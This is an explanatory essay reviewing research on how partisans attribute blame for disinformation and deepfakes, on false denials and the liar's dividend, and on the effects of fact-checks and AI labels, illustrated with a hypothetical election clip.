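Ruth's 70% suspicion of Brandt's side was an invented number. The nearest real measurement comes from *Seeing lies and laying blame*, for which Peach, Ripberger and colleagues (2024) asked 2,036 American adults how responsible various groups were for disinformation. The University of Oklahoma ran the nationally representative online survey in December 2021, about a year before ChatGPT popularized generative AI. The survey told respondents that disinformation meant false information spread intentionally to cause harm.

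### Agreement on the danger, disagreement on the culprit

Democrats and Republicans were about equally worried. On a scale from 0 (no risk) to 10 (extreme risk), Democrats rated the risk to national security at 6.40 on average and Republicans at 6.83, the widest gap in the five areas they rated. The other four were public health, the economy, the stability of the government and relations with other countries.

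Respondents then rated how responsible each of seven groups was for producing disinformation, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (fully). Peach and colleagues randomly assigned each person to answer about US politics, COVID-19, or international threats from adversaries such as Russia, China and North Korea. The table gives the average ratings.

| Group | US politics: Democrats | US politics: Republicans | International threats: Democrats | International threats: Republicans | COVID-19: Democrats | COVID-19: Republicans |
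|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign governments | 6.50 | 6.45 | 6.23 | 6.14 | 5.90 | 6.30 |
| Republican Party actors | 6.86 | 4.67 | 6.53 | 4.38 | 6.95 | 4.03 |
| Democratic Party actors | 4.52 | 7.55 | 4.36 | 6.18 | 4.44 | 6.68 |
| Right-wing actors | 7.15 | 5.06 | 6.84 | 5.06 | 7.22 | 5.07 |
| Left-wing actors | 5.32 | 7.77 | 5.25 | 6.41 | 5.09 | 6.33 |
| US government officials | 6.07 | 7.10 | 5.53 | 6.04 | 5.79 | 6.50 |
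| US citizens generally | 5.74 | 5.03 | 5.55 | 4.57 | 5.92 | 4.84 |

Democrats and Republicans mostly blamed each other's party, whatever the subject. After adjusting for age, gender, race, education and income, Peach and colleagues found that Republicans rated the Democratic Party's responsibility for political disinformation about 3 points higher than Democrats did, and the Republican Party's about 2.3 points lower. Both groups still assigned their own party some responsibility, with Democrats rating theirs 4.52 and Republicans 4.67, both close to the middle of the scale.

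Republicans and Democrats mostly agreed about foreign governments. Their average ratings differ by less than a tenth of a point on US politics and on international threats, although on COVID-19 the adjusted Republican rating is about a point higher. Peach and colleagues think this agreement could support policies against foreign disinformation. They expect it to weaken if a question named a particular foreign leader, such as Putin, because Americans already disagree about him along party lines.

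The two parties also agree less than they appear to. The question about international threats named three hostile states, yet Democrats rated right-wing actors and the Republican Party above foreign governments. Republicans rated left-wing actors above foreign governments and the Democratic Party equal to them. Many partisans seem to think their domestic opponents help make foreign disinformation.

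Respondents from both parties also suspected government officials, who would normally announce the source of a fake, and rated their responsibility above the midpoint on every subject. Republicans answering about US politics while a Democrat was president held officials more responsible (7.10) than foreign governments (6.45). Ruth's worry that the agency's verdict might be fixed would not be unusual among these respondents.

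These ratings are not probabilities, since a respondent could give every group a 10, but a crude conversion helps to compare real partisans with Ruth. Dividing the average Democrat's ratings for the Republican Party, foreign governments and the Democratic Party on US politics by their total gives 38%, 36% and 25%. The average Republican is nearly the mirror image, with 40% on the Democratic Party, 35% on foreign governments and 25% on the Republican Party. Ruth started at 70%, 20% and 10%, so she is far more lopsided than either. If a voter started from the average Democrat's shares and had Ruth's doubts about the agency, she would end up with 48% on the foreign state and 31% on the other party after the agency named a foreign state, so she would accept the finding that left Ruth unmoved. These are averages, though, and some partisans are surely as suspicious as Ruth.

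Peach and colleagues gave respondents no recording or other evidence to judge, so the ratings measure reputations. A person can think that Republicans produce a great deal of disinformation and still doubt that a Republican made a particular clip. Respondents could skip a question but could not choose "don't know," which is often the right answer for an anonymous fake. The published comparison also leaves out independents. Peach and colleagues argue that the 2021 answers still hold because the country is as partisan as it was then, which is plausible, but they had no later survey to check this.

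### When blaming the other side is a fair guess

When Democrats and Republicans each say the other party produces more political disinformation, they may well be judging different falsehoods. People asked about political disinformation probably think first of lies about their own party. Lies about a party tend to come from people who want it to lose, so both sides could be right about the examples they have in mind, though not about the same set of falsehoods.

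The same applies to Hale's clip. Brandt's supporters are natural suspects when a fake hurts Hale, as Hale's supporters would be if a fake hurt Brandt. Two camps that always blame each other may therefore be applying the same sensible rule about motive. They are biased only if they hold to that rule more firmly than the facts justify.

Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, ran a detector on images from 187,778 posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit during the federal campaign. It flagged 5.9% of election-related images as deepfakes. The rate was 9.2% for right-leaning accounts and 3.9% for left-leaning ones. The images that right-leaning accounts shared were also more often defamatory or conspiratorial.

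If both groups had posted the same number of images, right-leaning accounts would have posted 70% of the flagged ones. A left-leaning Canadian who put a 70% probability on a flagged image coming from the right would then have been well calibrated, and a right-leaning Canadian who put 70% on the left would have been badly wrong. But if left-leaning accounts had posted twice as many images as right-leaning ones, the right's share of flagged images would have been 54%.

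Even the 70% would be weak evidence about who made a particular clip. Livernoche and colleagues counted who shared deepfakes, and the person who shares a fake often did not make it. Most of the flagged images were benign or nonpolitical, and the harmful ones drew only 0.1% of all views on X. A difference between Canadian camps in 2025 is also weak evidence about American ones. The study does establish that the two sides can differ in their sharing of deepfakes, so if one party is more suspicious than the other, it is not necessarily more biased.

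### Judging an unwelcome message to be a machine's work

Party also affects whether people think something is forged. The largest body of experiments is about *bots*, social media accounts that software controls at least in part. *Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity* points out that people use the word loosely, for anything from a spammer to a fully automated account. This lets them dismiss an account whose politics they dislike by calling it a bot.

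Schweitzer, Dobson and Waytz (2023) describe a "political bot bias" in *Political bot bias in the perception of online discourse*. According to the summary on Kellogg Insight's *Kyle Dobson* page, people are more inclined to attribute messages to bots when the messages contradict their political ideology, which polarizes society further. In the terms of Hale's clip, they are judging whether a person or a machine produced the message, and deciding that it was a machine removes a human opponent from the argument.

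People also mistake bots on their own side for humans. *Asymmetrical perceptions of partisan political bots* (2020) reports an experiment in which 656 participants tried to tell bots with partisan personas from human users on Twitter. Republicans did worse than Democrats and were more likely to take conservative bots for people. Part of the difference may come from the profiles themselves, since the conservative ones were generally more confusing.

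*Not our kind of crowd!* (2025) addresses responsibility more directly. In a survey of 452 Twitter users, people tended to attribute the dangers of bots to their political adversaries and not to see bots as a threat to everyone. In a separate experiment, 619 participants tried to tell human profiles from bots, and their politics explained systematic errors. The researchers knew the right answers, so this result is stronger than a survey of opinions. It still does not show that anybody reasoned badly, since a sincere but mistaken prior belief about which party runs most bots would produce the same errors.

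Barari, Lucas and Munger found a similar pattern with videos in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, using deepfakes they made with industry partners and a professional actor. Participants found these deepfakes about as believable as the same kind of misinformation in text or audio. In a follow-up task, participants often mistook authentic videos for deepfakes when the videos showed a politician from their own party in a scandal. Telling people about deepfakes or prompting them to think about accuracy sometimes reduced these errors, but only somewhat.

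Mistaking a real scandal for a fake matters more for blame than the credibility result does, because it leaves people looking for a forger who does not exist. Barari and colleagues did not ask participants whom they suspected.

Outside the laboratory, people can reject a fake without recognising it as fake. In March 2024 an Israeli news presenter, Jonny Gould, posted a recording in which General al-Burhan, the head of Sudan's army, seemed to order soldiers to occupy civilians' homes. Sudanese fact-checkers found that AI had generated it. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) analysed the comments on the post and found that most commenters distrusted the recording, but only 10.3% of comments mentioned the use of AI. Commenters mostly judged the recording by who had posted it and whether the story fitted their politics. Some believed the audio and rejected only Gould's account of what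 it meant.

The Sudanese commenters were right to distrust the recording, but their reasons would have led them to distrust a genuine one just as quickly. Because people choose whether to comment, the 10.3% cannot represent Sudanese opinion. The pattern suggests that most viewers never consider the forensic question, so a later forensic report would address something they had not asked about.

### What voters do once they have a culprit

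Campaigns make accusations because they expect them to hurt the accused. In *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2026) tested this expectation in three studies with more than 7,600 Americans between April and June 2024. They preregistered their hypotheses.

In an initial survey, researchers asked 1,199 Americans about 15 ways campaigns might use AI. Of those who rated deepfakes that attack an opponent, 72% were worried and 68% thought the practice violated campaign norms. For using AI to allocate a campaign's resources, 50% were worried and 48% saw a norm violation. News coverage of AI in American elections also focuses on deception. In a sample of 3,333 articles, Jungherr and colleagues found that 64% dealt with deception and only 9% with ordinary uses such as running a campaign or reaching voters.

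The experiment most directly relevant to blame had 4,451 participants, in separate samples of 1,489 Democrats, 1,485 Republicans and 1,477 independents. Some read about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic candidates, some read about similar uses by Republican candidates, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated the parties.

Neither party lost significant favorability among its supporters, its opponents or independents. Jungherr and colleagues also ran equivalence tests, which check whether an effect is small enough to ignore rather than just undetected, and these ruled out substantial shifts in every group. Partisans who read about their own party's conduct saw it as a violation of norms but did not like the party any less.

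Jungherr and colleagues attribute this to loyalty, with partisans disapproving in principle but refusing to punish their own side. That may explain the supporters, but it cannot explain the independents, who had no party to protect. Opponents may have already disliked the accused party so much that their opinion of it could hardly get worse. Everyone may also have already assumed that politicians do this kind of thing, and so learned nothing new. A short written description is also a weak stimulus, as Jungherr and colleagues acknowledge, compared with hearing a candidate's cloned voice and then a week of coverage about it.

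Reading about AI deception increased support for restricting AI. In a separate experiment with 1,985 people, 38% of those who had read about campaigns using AI to deceive agreed that the development and use of powerful AI should stop immediately, compared with 29% of the control group. In the party experiment, the accused party kept its popularity, but Democrats became more favorable to a halt whichever party the text accused. Republicans started out more favorable to a halt, at 39% compared with 28% for Democrats.

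*Campaign Deepfakes and Affective Polarization* (Neyazi, Tan and Kuru, 2025) tested whether news that the other side was using deepfakes would increase *affective polarization*, the gap between how people feel about their own side and how they feel about the other. In the experiment, 1,627 people read news stories that varied in how they covered the growing use of deepfakes in India's 2024 national election. News about the other side's deepfakes did not increase polarization, whether measured by feelings toward coalitions, parties or leaders. People who approved of candidates using AI were less polarized to begin with, but the stories did not polarize them either.

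The two experiments took place in very different party systems, so their agreement carries some weight. But they don't show that accusations over a fake are harmless. Both sets of researchers told participants about a practice rather than showing them an attack on somebody they supported. They measured liking, but not belief in a clip or turnout, and Hale's campaign may have other reasons to accuse Brandt. It wants voters to stop believing the clip, and pointing to a forger makes a forgery easier to imagine. It may also want its supporters angry enough to vote.

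Reactions to an ordinary falsehood from a known politician are also less partisan than one might expect. *Actual and Perceived Partisan Bias in Judgments of Political Misinformation as Lies* (Reins and Wiegmann) reports two preregistered experiments in which 1,040 participants judged whether politicians who had spread false or misleading information had lied. Sharing a party with the politician only weakly affected their judgments. These participants knew who had spoken, unlike people responding to an anonymous fake. One interpretation is that party matters most when people lack facts, but testing this would require the same people to judge both kinds of case.

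### Whose word people accept about a culprit

What people conclude from an agency's finding depends on how far they trust the agency. The best evidence on this comes from cyberattacks, because American officials have said publicly who carried out many of them. In *Cheerleading in Cyberspace*, Leal and Musgrave (2022) combined a survey with two experiments on how Americans judge such claims. They found that Democrats and Republicans disagreed, especially over how much of a threat Russia posed in cyberspace.

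They then tested whether the division was sincere or reflected *partisan cheerleading*, in which people give the answer that supports their party instead of the one they believe. Their first experiment varied who endorsed an attribution and whether retaliation would follow from it. Democrats and Republicans responded alike when independent observers endorsed the attribution. When it was tied to retaliation that President Trump was proposing, Democrats appeared to answer strategically to avoid endorsing his proposal.

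In the second experiment, members of the two parties responded similarly to each other, and both groups responded much more favorably to assessments by independent experts than to those by intelligence agencies. Leal and Musgrave conclude that the polarization is superficial and looks more like cheerleading than sincere disagreement.

Ruth honestly distrusts the agency, and Dana turned against it because it cleared Brandt. The result adds a third kind of voter, the cheerleader, who accepts the finding privately but denies it to the pollster. Some of the 2- and 3-point gaps that Peach and colleagues measured may come from cheerleaders, since people face no consequences for blaming the other party in a survey. Cheerleaders are less of a problem for an investigator, who does not need to persuade them. But if a government needs public support before it acts, an insincere refusal to accept the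 finding can have the same effect as a sincere one.

The preference for independent experts fits the earlier calculation, in which a second body that Ruth trusted changed her mind when the agency could not. It is less certain that a particular group of experts would keep its credibility through a real dispute, because the experts in a survey experiment have no names, funders or past statements to attack. Peach and colleagues recall the Disinformation Governance Board, which the Biden administration tried to set up in the Department of Homeland Security and disbanded after Republicans accused it of planning to censor conservatives.

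*Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024) describes an experiment in which 2,025 Americans chose between hypothetical cyberattacks and responses. It looks for an "uncertainty threshold", or how confident an attribution must be before the public supports economic, diplomatic or military action. In Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024), Shandler, one of the researchers, argues that people use mental shortcuts and that voters will not support retaliation after every attack.

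A voter who demands less certainty before punishing a rival country than before punishing an ally is not necessarily prejudiced. Wrongly punishing an ally may do more damage, which raises the threshold for acting under the decision rule from the last section. But if investigators are 70% sure after considering everything, including the rival's record, the rule does not allow a voter to add suspicion because the suspect is a rival, since that counts the record twice. An experiment that gives people only a percentage cannot distinguish a lower threshold for rivals from this double counting.

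Tomz and Weeks, in *Public Opinion and Foreign Electoral Intervention* (2020), tested how Americans react to foreign interference in elections when the culprit is undisputed. According to their summary for a general audience, quoted by Election Law Blog, they surveyed 2,948 adults in March and April 2018 about a hypothetical 2024 presidential election in which China, Turkey or Pakistan might get involved. They randomly assigned participants to four groups. In one group the country stayed out, and in the others it interfered to different degrees, from endorsing a candidate to threats and covert operations.

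Only 5% of participants disapproved of a foreign country that stayed out of the election. An endorsement alone raised disapproval by 35 percentage points, and disapproval rose further with the level of interference. Americans were more likely to condemn the interference, lose faith in democracy and want retaliation when it favored the other party than when it favored their own. They rejected military responses even when their own party was the target.

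Tomz and Weeks told participants who had interfered and for whom, so the partisan difference cannot come from different beliefs about those facts. People disagreed about how bad the interference was, so they would also disagree about how bad it is to spare a guilty state compared with punishing the wrong one. Suppose Ruth thinks sparing the foreign state behind Hale's clip would be four times as bad as punishing the wrong one. She will want sanctions if she thinks the suspected state is more than 20% likely to be guilty. If Carl, whose candidate gained from the clip, thinks punishing the wrong state would be four times as bad as sparing the guilty one, his threshold is 80%. If both believe the agency and think the suspected state is 67% likely to be guilty, Ruth will want sanctions and Carl will not.

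Peach and colleagues found that Democrats and Republicans agree that foreign governments produce disinformation, but the question mentioned no beneficiary. A fake that appears three days before a vote always has one, and announcing that a foreign state made it implies to half the voters that a foreign power is on their side. The finding therefore gives less reason to hope that the parties would agree about such a fake.

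### An experiment that would ask who made it

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that shows people an anonymous fake and asks them who made it. Peach and colleagues asked people who produces disinformation but did not show them any. Barari and colleagues showed participants fakes but asked only whether they were real. In the other experiments on deceptive AI, cyberattacks and foreign interference, researchers told participants who was responsible or gave them a claim about who was. It is therefore reasonable to infer from related results that people tend to blame the opposing party for anonymous fakes, but the size of this tendency is unknown.

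The hardest part of filling the gap would be knowing who made each fake. The makers of fakes found online are usually unknown, so researchers could not tell a biased guess from a good one. They could instead have equal numbers of Democratic and Republican volunteers each use the same voice-cloning tool to forge a clip that embarrasses a fictional candidate with a party label. The researchers would then know who made every clip, and no real politician would be smeared.

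The researchers would choose the volunteers' targets at random for half of the clips and let volunteers choose their own for the other half, where most would presumably attack the other party. Participants would hear a clip, learn that it was forged and how the volunteers came to make it, and divide 100 points between a Democratic and a Republican maker. If the target was chosen at random, the right answer is 50 points each, however damaging the clip is to one side, so giving more points to the opposing party would be a mistake. If 85% of the volunteers who picked their own target attacked the other party, the right answer for a clip that hurts a Democrat is 85 points on a Republican.

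Democrats and Republicans who hear the same clip with the same explanation should give the same answer. Any steady difference between them would be a partisan effect, which researchers could identify without guessing at anyone's priors. Another group would hear the clips with no explanation and choose from a longer list of answers, including a foreign state, the victim's own side, a prankster with no political aim and "I can't tell". Their answers would measure how lopsided suspicion is in ordinary conditions, though not whether it is justified, and would provide a real figure to compare with Ruth's 70%.

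After the first answer, an analyst known to be right two times in three would name one of the parties, as in Tappin and colleagues' study of political statements. A participant who starts with 50 points on each party and follows Bayes' rule should put 67 points on a party if the analyst names it and 33 if the analyst names the other. If Republicans instead put 80 points on a Democratic maker when the analyst names Democrats, and 45 when the analyst names Republicans, their answers average 62.5. They would have become more suspicious of Democrats overall, even though the evidence was just as likely to clear them.

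Paying some participants more the closer their points come to the truth would discourage cheerleading, and comparing them with unpaid participants would show how much of it there is. The researchers could then ask which responses participants would support, from restricting an account to prosecution or sanctions, to see whether supporters of the two parties have different thresholds for acting on the same belief.

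The study would be affordable. If answers vary with a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting a 5-point difference between two groups with 80% probability takes about 390 people in each. Two parties of participants, two parties of victims and three versions of the explanation make 12 groups, or about 4,700 people. Jungherr and colleagues recruited nearly that many for their party experiment. Repeating the whole study without payment would double the number of people needed.

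A laboratory experiment would still miss much of what happens in an election. Participants would have no candidate who could lose, no friends passing the clip around and no campaign telling them whom to blame. Researchers could study voters under these influences by using a standing panel. Panel members would divide their points among the suspects on the day a real fake appeared, and again whenever officials, experts or the campaigns named somebody. If investigators eventually found the maker, researchers could score the early guesses against the truth. They would have to recruit the panel before the clip appeared, because after the first evening many answers would only repeat what Hale's or Brandt's campaign had already said.

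## Experiments on false denials, corrections and labels

If Hale really did promise to close the rural hospitals, her campaign falsely called the clip a forgery when it could have kept quiet or apologized. Researchers can measure how much such a denial helps a politician by showing people a real scandal, varying only the politician's response, and comparing people's opinions of the politician afterwards.

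*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five preregistered survey experiments on whether false denials benefit the people who make them. The experiments ran from February 2021 to November 2022 with 15,287 American adults, making this the largest test of the question.

### What a false denial is worth

Each participant learned about a real scandal in which one of four former politicians had made an insensitive or embarrassing remark. *Supporting Material for "The Liar's Dividend"* lists them as the Democrats Jesse Jackson and John Murtha and the Republicans Tim James and Todd Akin. In four of the studies, the politician then either did not respond or falsely claimed that the story was misinformation.

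Schiff and colleagues wrote two versions of the false claim. One, which they call *informational uncertainty*, raised general doubt, with the politician saying that "you can't know what's true these days with so much misinformation out there". The other, *oppositional rallying*, blamed political opponents and called on supporters to rally.

Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician, and the researchers combined the answers into one score. They report changes in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers vary. A gain of 0.2 standard deviations would lift an average person's score above those of about 58% of people who saw no response.

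Among participants who read about the scandal, raising doubt increased support for the politician by an average of 0.17 standard deviations across the four studies, and blaming opponents increased it by 0.21. In the first study, 44% of those who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw a false claim.

Blame raised support for the politician by 0.28 standard deviations among members of the politician's own party and by 0.17 among members of the other party. Schiff and colleagues had expected it to work mainly on the politician's own party. The table shows raw answers from the supplement to the statement "I would support the politician", given by people who read about the scandal in the November 2022 study that compared text with video.

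| Politician's response | Own party: agree | Own party: strongly disagree | Independents: agree | Independents: strongly disagree | Other party: agree | Other party: strongly disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 12% | 11% | 31% | 3% | 72% |
| Raises doubt | 40% | 4% | 13% | 17% | 6% | 55% |
| Blames opponents | 36% | 4% | 14% | 17% | 4% | 59% |

The false claims persuaded almost nobody from the other party to support the politician. They turned some firm opponents into milder ones, which hardly matters in an election. The useful gain was in the politician's own party, where the share offering support rose from 23% to 36% or 40%. Hale would care most about those people three days before a vote. The sample included few Republicans, so most people in the "other party" columns were Democrats judging a Republican.

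These comparisons are all with silence, so they measure the benefit of denying a story, which politicians did long before deepfakes. The liar's dividend is narrower because it depends on the public knowing about fakes. The third study, with 2,996 people in October 2021, comes closest to testing it. The politician in that study either raised doubt about the story by mentioning misinformation, flatly denied it without mentioning misinformation, or apologized.

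Raising doubt won 0.10 standard deviations more support than apologizing, while a flat denial did not do significantly better than an apology. But the difference between raising doubt and flatly denying was only 0.06 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Schiff and colleagues suggest that liars may gain no more today than they ever did, or that flat denials may also work better now that everyone has heard of fakes. They can't tell from their data which explanation is right. Lying won more support than silence or an apology, but nobody knows how much of that benefit depends on the existence of fakes.

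It is also unclear how many people believed the lie. In three of the studies, the false claims had no significant effect on belief in the story. The last study used a more precise question, whether the politician "really said" the words, and belief fell from 44% to 36% when the politician raised doubt and to 35% when the politician blamed opponents. Schiff and colleagues suspect that some people also reward a politician for fighting back.

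The experiments could overstate the benefit of a denial, because participants saw it immediately after the scandal with nobody else arguing about it. They could also understate the benefit, because the politicians had left politics and the remarks were fairly minor. In the four studies that used one survey platform, only 37% to 44% of respondents passed both attention checks, but the effects were as large or larger among those who did.

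### Blaming opponents is an attribution

Schiff and colleagues based the two strategies on real denials. In 2017 Jim Fouts, the mayor of Warren, Michigan, was confronted with audio tapes of himself making derogatory comments about women and Black people. He called them "phony, engineered tapes" and said his opponents were releasing them to hijack a Martin Luther King Day ceremony. Experts confirmed that the tapes were genuine.

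That October, Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, responded to images of police violence in Catalonia by saying he had "seen fake photos that date back to 2012" and asking for patience. Independent observers and experts found the reporting credible. Some old photos may have been circulating, as often happens in a crisis, but that would not be evidence that the new ones were fake.

Dastis questioned the images without saying who was behind them, whereas Fouts named a culprit. When a politician accuses opponents of forging a genuine recording, the attribution must be wrong because there was no forger. The partisan suspicion in the surveys differs because it may be sincere. Ruth may believe that Brandt's side made the clip, but Hale knows whether she said the words.

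Blaming an opponent also does damage that general doubt does not, since Brandt would have to prove that he did not do something. An accusation is harder to drop than general doubt. Fouts could not have admitted that the tapes were real without withdrawing his charge against his opponents.

When a scandal was reported in text, politicians gained about as much from casting doubt on the story as from blaming someone for it, so a politician who only wants to survive the story has no strong reason to accuse anyone. Schiff and colleagues did not ask participants what they thought of the party the politician blamed, so the harm to that party is unknown. It may be small, since the accused parties in Jungherr and colleagues' experiment lost no significant favorability.

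### When the evidence is on video

In two of the studies, Schiff and colleagues showed half the participants a video of the scandal and gave the other half a transcript. Politicians caught on video called it a deepfake. Raising doubt did not significantly increase support for them in either study. Blaming opponents did not help in February 2021, but it increased support by 0.14 standard deviations in November 2022.

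By the second survey, only 8% of respondents had not heard of deepfakes, down from 22%. That survey also came just after the midterm elections, when party feeling may have been stronger, and it used a different pool of respondents. Schiff and colleagues could not tell which of these changes mattered, and one success in four attempts is weak evidence. But the successful strategy was the one that named a culprit. General doubt may not be enough to make people disbelieve a video, and they may need an account of who would have faked it.

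The politicians shown on video also had to make a bolder claim. A politician can call a written story false without explaining where it came from, but calling a video a deepfake implies that somebody made it. Schiff and colleagues note that this difference, as well as people's trust in video, could explain part of the result.

In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel thought it premature to conclude that false denials fail against video. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, a genuine clip of an American politician slurring through a speech. The politician was either Dade Phelan, the Republican speaker of the Texas House, or Robin Comey, a Democratic state representative in Connecticut. Participants were asked to imagine finding the clip on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. They then read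 a statement, supposedly from the politician, that either called the video a deepfake or apologized.

On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, Phelan scored 4.39 after the deepfake claim and 2.97 after the apology. Comey scored 4.07 and 3.01. The difference is about one standard deviation, ten times the advantage that raising doubt had over apologizing in Schiff and colleagues' text experiment. Participants were also more likely to think the video was manipulated after the deepfake claim. On a scale where 4 meant undecided, they gave Phelan's clip 5.21 after the claim and 4.09 after the apology, so on average they were undecided even when he had apparently admitted it was real.

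The two teams agree that lying works better than apologizing. They seem to disagree about whether lying works against video, but Schiff and colleagues compared the lie with silence, while Grohmann and colleagues compared it with an apology. A politician who apologizes for being drunk at work confirms an allegation that slurred speech alone leaves open, and that could have lowered the ratings a great deal. If a silent politician would also have scored about 4.2, the deepfake claim didn't help, and the whole difference came from the harm done by apologizing. Grohmann and colleagues acknowledge that they had no silent condition, and Schiff and colleagues never tested an apology against video, so both sets of results could be right.

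Other differences could also matter. Grohmann and colleagues point out that respondents found half of the videos in the earlier studies somewhat familiar, and a clip that people recognise is harder to dismiss. Their German participants did not know the politicians and could not vote for them, so the experiment provides no evidence about partisanship. Public awareness of deepfakes had also grown by 2024.

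Grohmann and colleagues estimate that believing the video was fake accounts for only about a sixth of the gain in leadership ratings. As in the American experiments, much of the gain from lying did not depend on people believing the lie. Trust in the media did not differ between the two groups, whereas Schiff and colleagues found it 0.12 standard deviations lower after a response that raised doubt than after an apology. Grohmann and colleagues' sample of 182 people is too small to detect a difference of that size.

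In a two-wave experiment with 788 people in the second wave, Marquart, of the University of Copenhagen, found that calling an authentic video misinformation or disinformation made it less credible. The effect lasted three days and appeared even when the accusation came after a delay, but the accusation did not change participants' views on the policy discussed in the video. Participants found an accusation of disinformation less believable than the milder accusation of misinformation. This fits the idea that people are less likely to believe a politician who calls a video a deepfake than one who makes a milder accusation.

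### Partisans who doubt real footage unprompted

Some partisans reject genuine recordings even without a denial from the politician. In a detection task in fall 2020, Barari, Lucas and Munger had participants judge a feed of eight news videos and found that people mistake their own side's real scandals for deepfakes. *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, from Washington University in St. Louis, gives figures for two of the genuine clips.

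One clip was leaked footage of President Obama hinting at a post-election deal with the Russian president. Half of Republicans thought it was authentic, compared with 20% of Democrats. The other showed President Trump urging Americans to take precautions against COVID-19, which made him look responsible. 81% of Republicans thought it was real, compared with 58% of Democrats. Democrats were less likely than Republicans to believe either clip, although the first embarrassed a Democrat and the second flattered a Republican.

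People disagreed along party lines more about the real clips than about the deepfakes, which they judged mainly by how outlandish the content was. Only 21% recognized as fake a clip of Hillary Clinton making an uncontroversial point about a tax plan, but 89% recognized as fake one of Trump resigning before the election.

These differences may not be entirely due to bias. The Obama footage was years old by 2020, and Republicans may have been more likely to remember it, so they may have recognised the clip rather than guessed. Whatever the reason, a politician who falsely denies a recording is telling supporters something many of them already think. If Hale's supporters are like the Democrats who saw the Obama clip, most of them would doubt the recording before her press office said anything.

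### What corrections repair

In Schiff and colleagues' second study, some participants who had seen a politician falsely cast doubt on a report of their comments then read a statement from a nonpartisan fact-checking organization. The statement said there was evidence that the politician did make the comments "as originally reported". Without the fact-check, the false claim increased support for the politician by 0.08 standard deviations. With it, support was 0.01 standard deviations lower than for a politician who had said nothing.

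The result is encouraging but weak, because the gain that the fact-check erased was barely distinguishable from zero in that study. Schiff and colleagues tested the fact-check only against the strategy of raising doubt, so nobody knows whether it would work against a politician who had blamed opponents and could call the fact-checkers opponents too. Outside a survey, many people would never see the correction. When the researchers offered links on how to spot fake news at the end of the study, fewer than 2% of participants clicked on one.

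Clearing the victim of a fake seems to be harder. In *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors*, Hameleers, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands three times over a week in 2021. Some saw a genuine political address and others a deepfake. In the American deepfake, Nancy Pelosi seemed to sympathize with the rioters who had stormed the Capitol. In the Dutch one, Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, delivered an extremist speech against immigrants.

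In *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, Petrova (2026) summarises results showing that participants found the deepfakes far less believable than the genuine videos but still thought less of the politicians after watching them. Supporters' opinions fell the most, probably because opponents' ratings were already too low to fall much further. A point-by-point fact-check straight after the video reduced belief in it further but did not repair the politician's reputation. A media literacy warning beforehand did almost nothing.

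Most of the damage had faded by the third survey, at the end of the week. That would be too late for Hale if the clip is fake, because the vote is only three days away. The damage may also fade more slowly in a real campaign, where people would hear the clip again. Americans in the experiment who saw the fake twice thought even less of Pelosi, although they did not find it any more believable.

Clark and Lewandowsky, in *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*, also found that a deepfake can still influence people who have been warned about it. In Schiff and colleagues' study, confirming that a scandal was real erased the benefit the liar had gained by denying it, but in Hameleers and colleagues' experiment, exposing a fake scandal did not undo the harm to its victim.

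*An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) compared researcher-made deepfakes with false stories in text and synthetic audio. The deepfakes planted false memories of scandals and in some cases reduced voting intention by up to 20%, but they were not consistently more effective than text. In a follow-up with 300 people, the researchers explained afterwards that the scandals were invented and found no lasting change in beliefs or memories.

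Such an explanation may succeed where a fact-check fails because it comes from the people who made the fake. They can tell participants who forged it, how and why, which leaves little to dispute. A fact-checker can usually say only that a clip is false, so viewers may still wonder whether it was partly true. If this is right, identifying the forger would help to repair Hale's reputation as well as to punish the person responsible. Nobody has yet tested this by giving people the same correction with and without a named culprit.

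### What labels do

Platforms can also label a clip while people watch it. Tenhundfeld, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker*, showed 204 people 51 short clips of President Biden between August 2021 and April 2023. Each clip was labeled as either an actual video or a deepfake. Later in the same session, participants read the statements from the clips and tried to remember how each had been labeled.

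Participants correctly remembered 93.8% of the deepfakes as fake and 84.2% of the real clips as real. The labels worked well, but participants misremembered real clips as deepfakes more often than the reverse. That pattern would benefit a politician who wants people to forget that a recording was real.

The evidence for the second half of the title is mixed. In a regression that controlled for other differences between participants, people who disliked Biden were better at remembering which clips were deepfakes. Tenhundfeld and colleagues think people examine a message more closely when they distrust the speaker. But memory did not differ significantly in a direct comparison of people with different opinions of Biden, or in a comparison of the parties.

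Republicans found the invented statements more believable than Democrats did, including one in which Biden promised to stop any investigation of his son. People who found the statements more believable were worse at remembering which were fake. People who dislike a politician may therefore pay closer attention to the label but also find the fake more plausible, and these effects could partly cancel out.

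AI labels affect credibility more than opinion. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), an experiment on a probability sample of British adults, found that an AI label made people rate an article as less accurate but had few wider effects. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), people read policy messages with an AI label, a human label or no label. The messages were equally persuasive in all three cases, regardless of the reader's party. An AI label is therefore unlikely to undo the effect of a fake, just as the fact-check did not restore Pelosi's reputation.

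*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) describes two studies in which warnings made people more skeptical of both genuine videos and deepfakes. If the clip is real, a vague warning that fakes are circulating would help Hale more than a label on a specific clip from someone who has checked it.

### Whether results from 2021 and 2022 still hold

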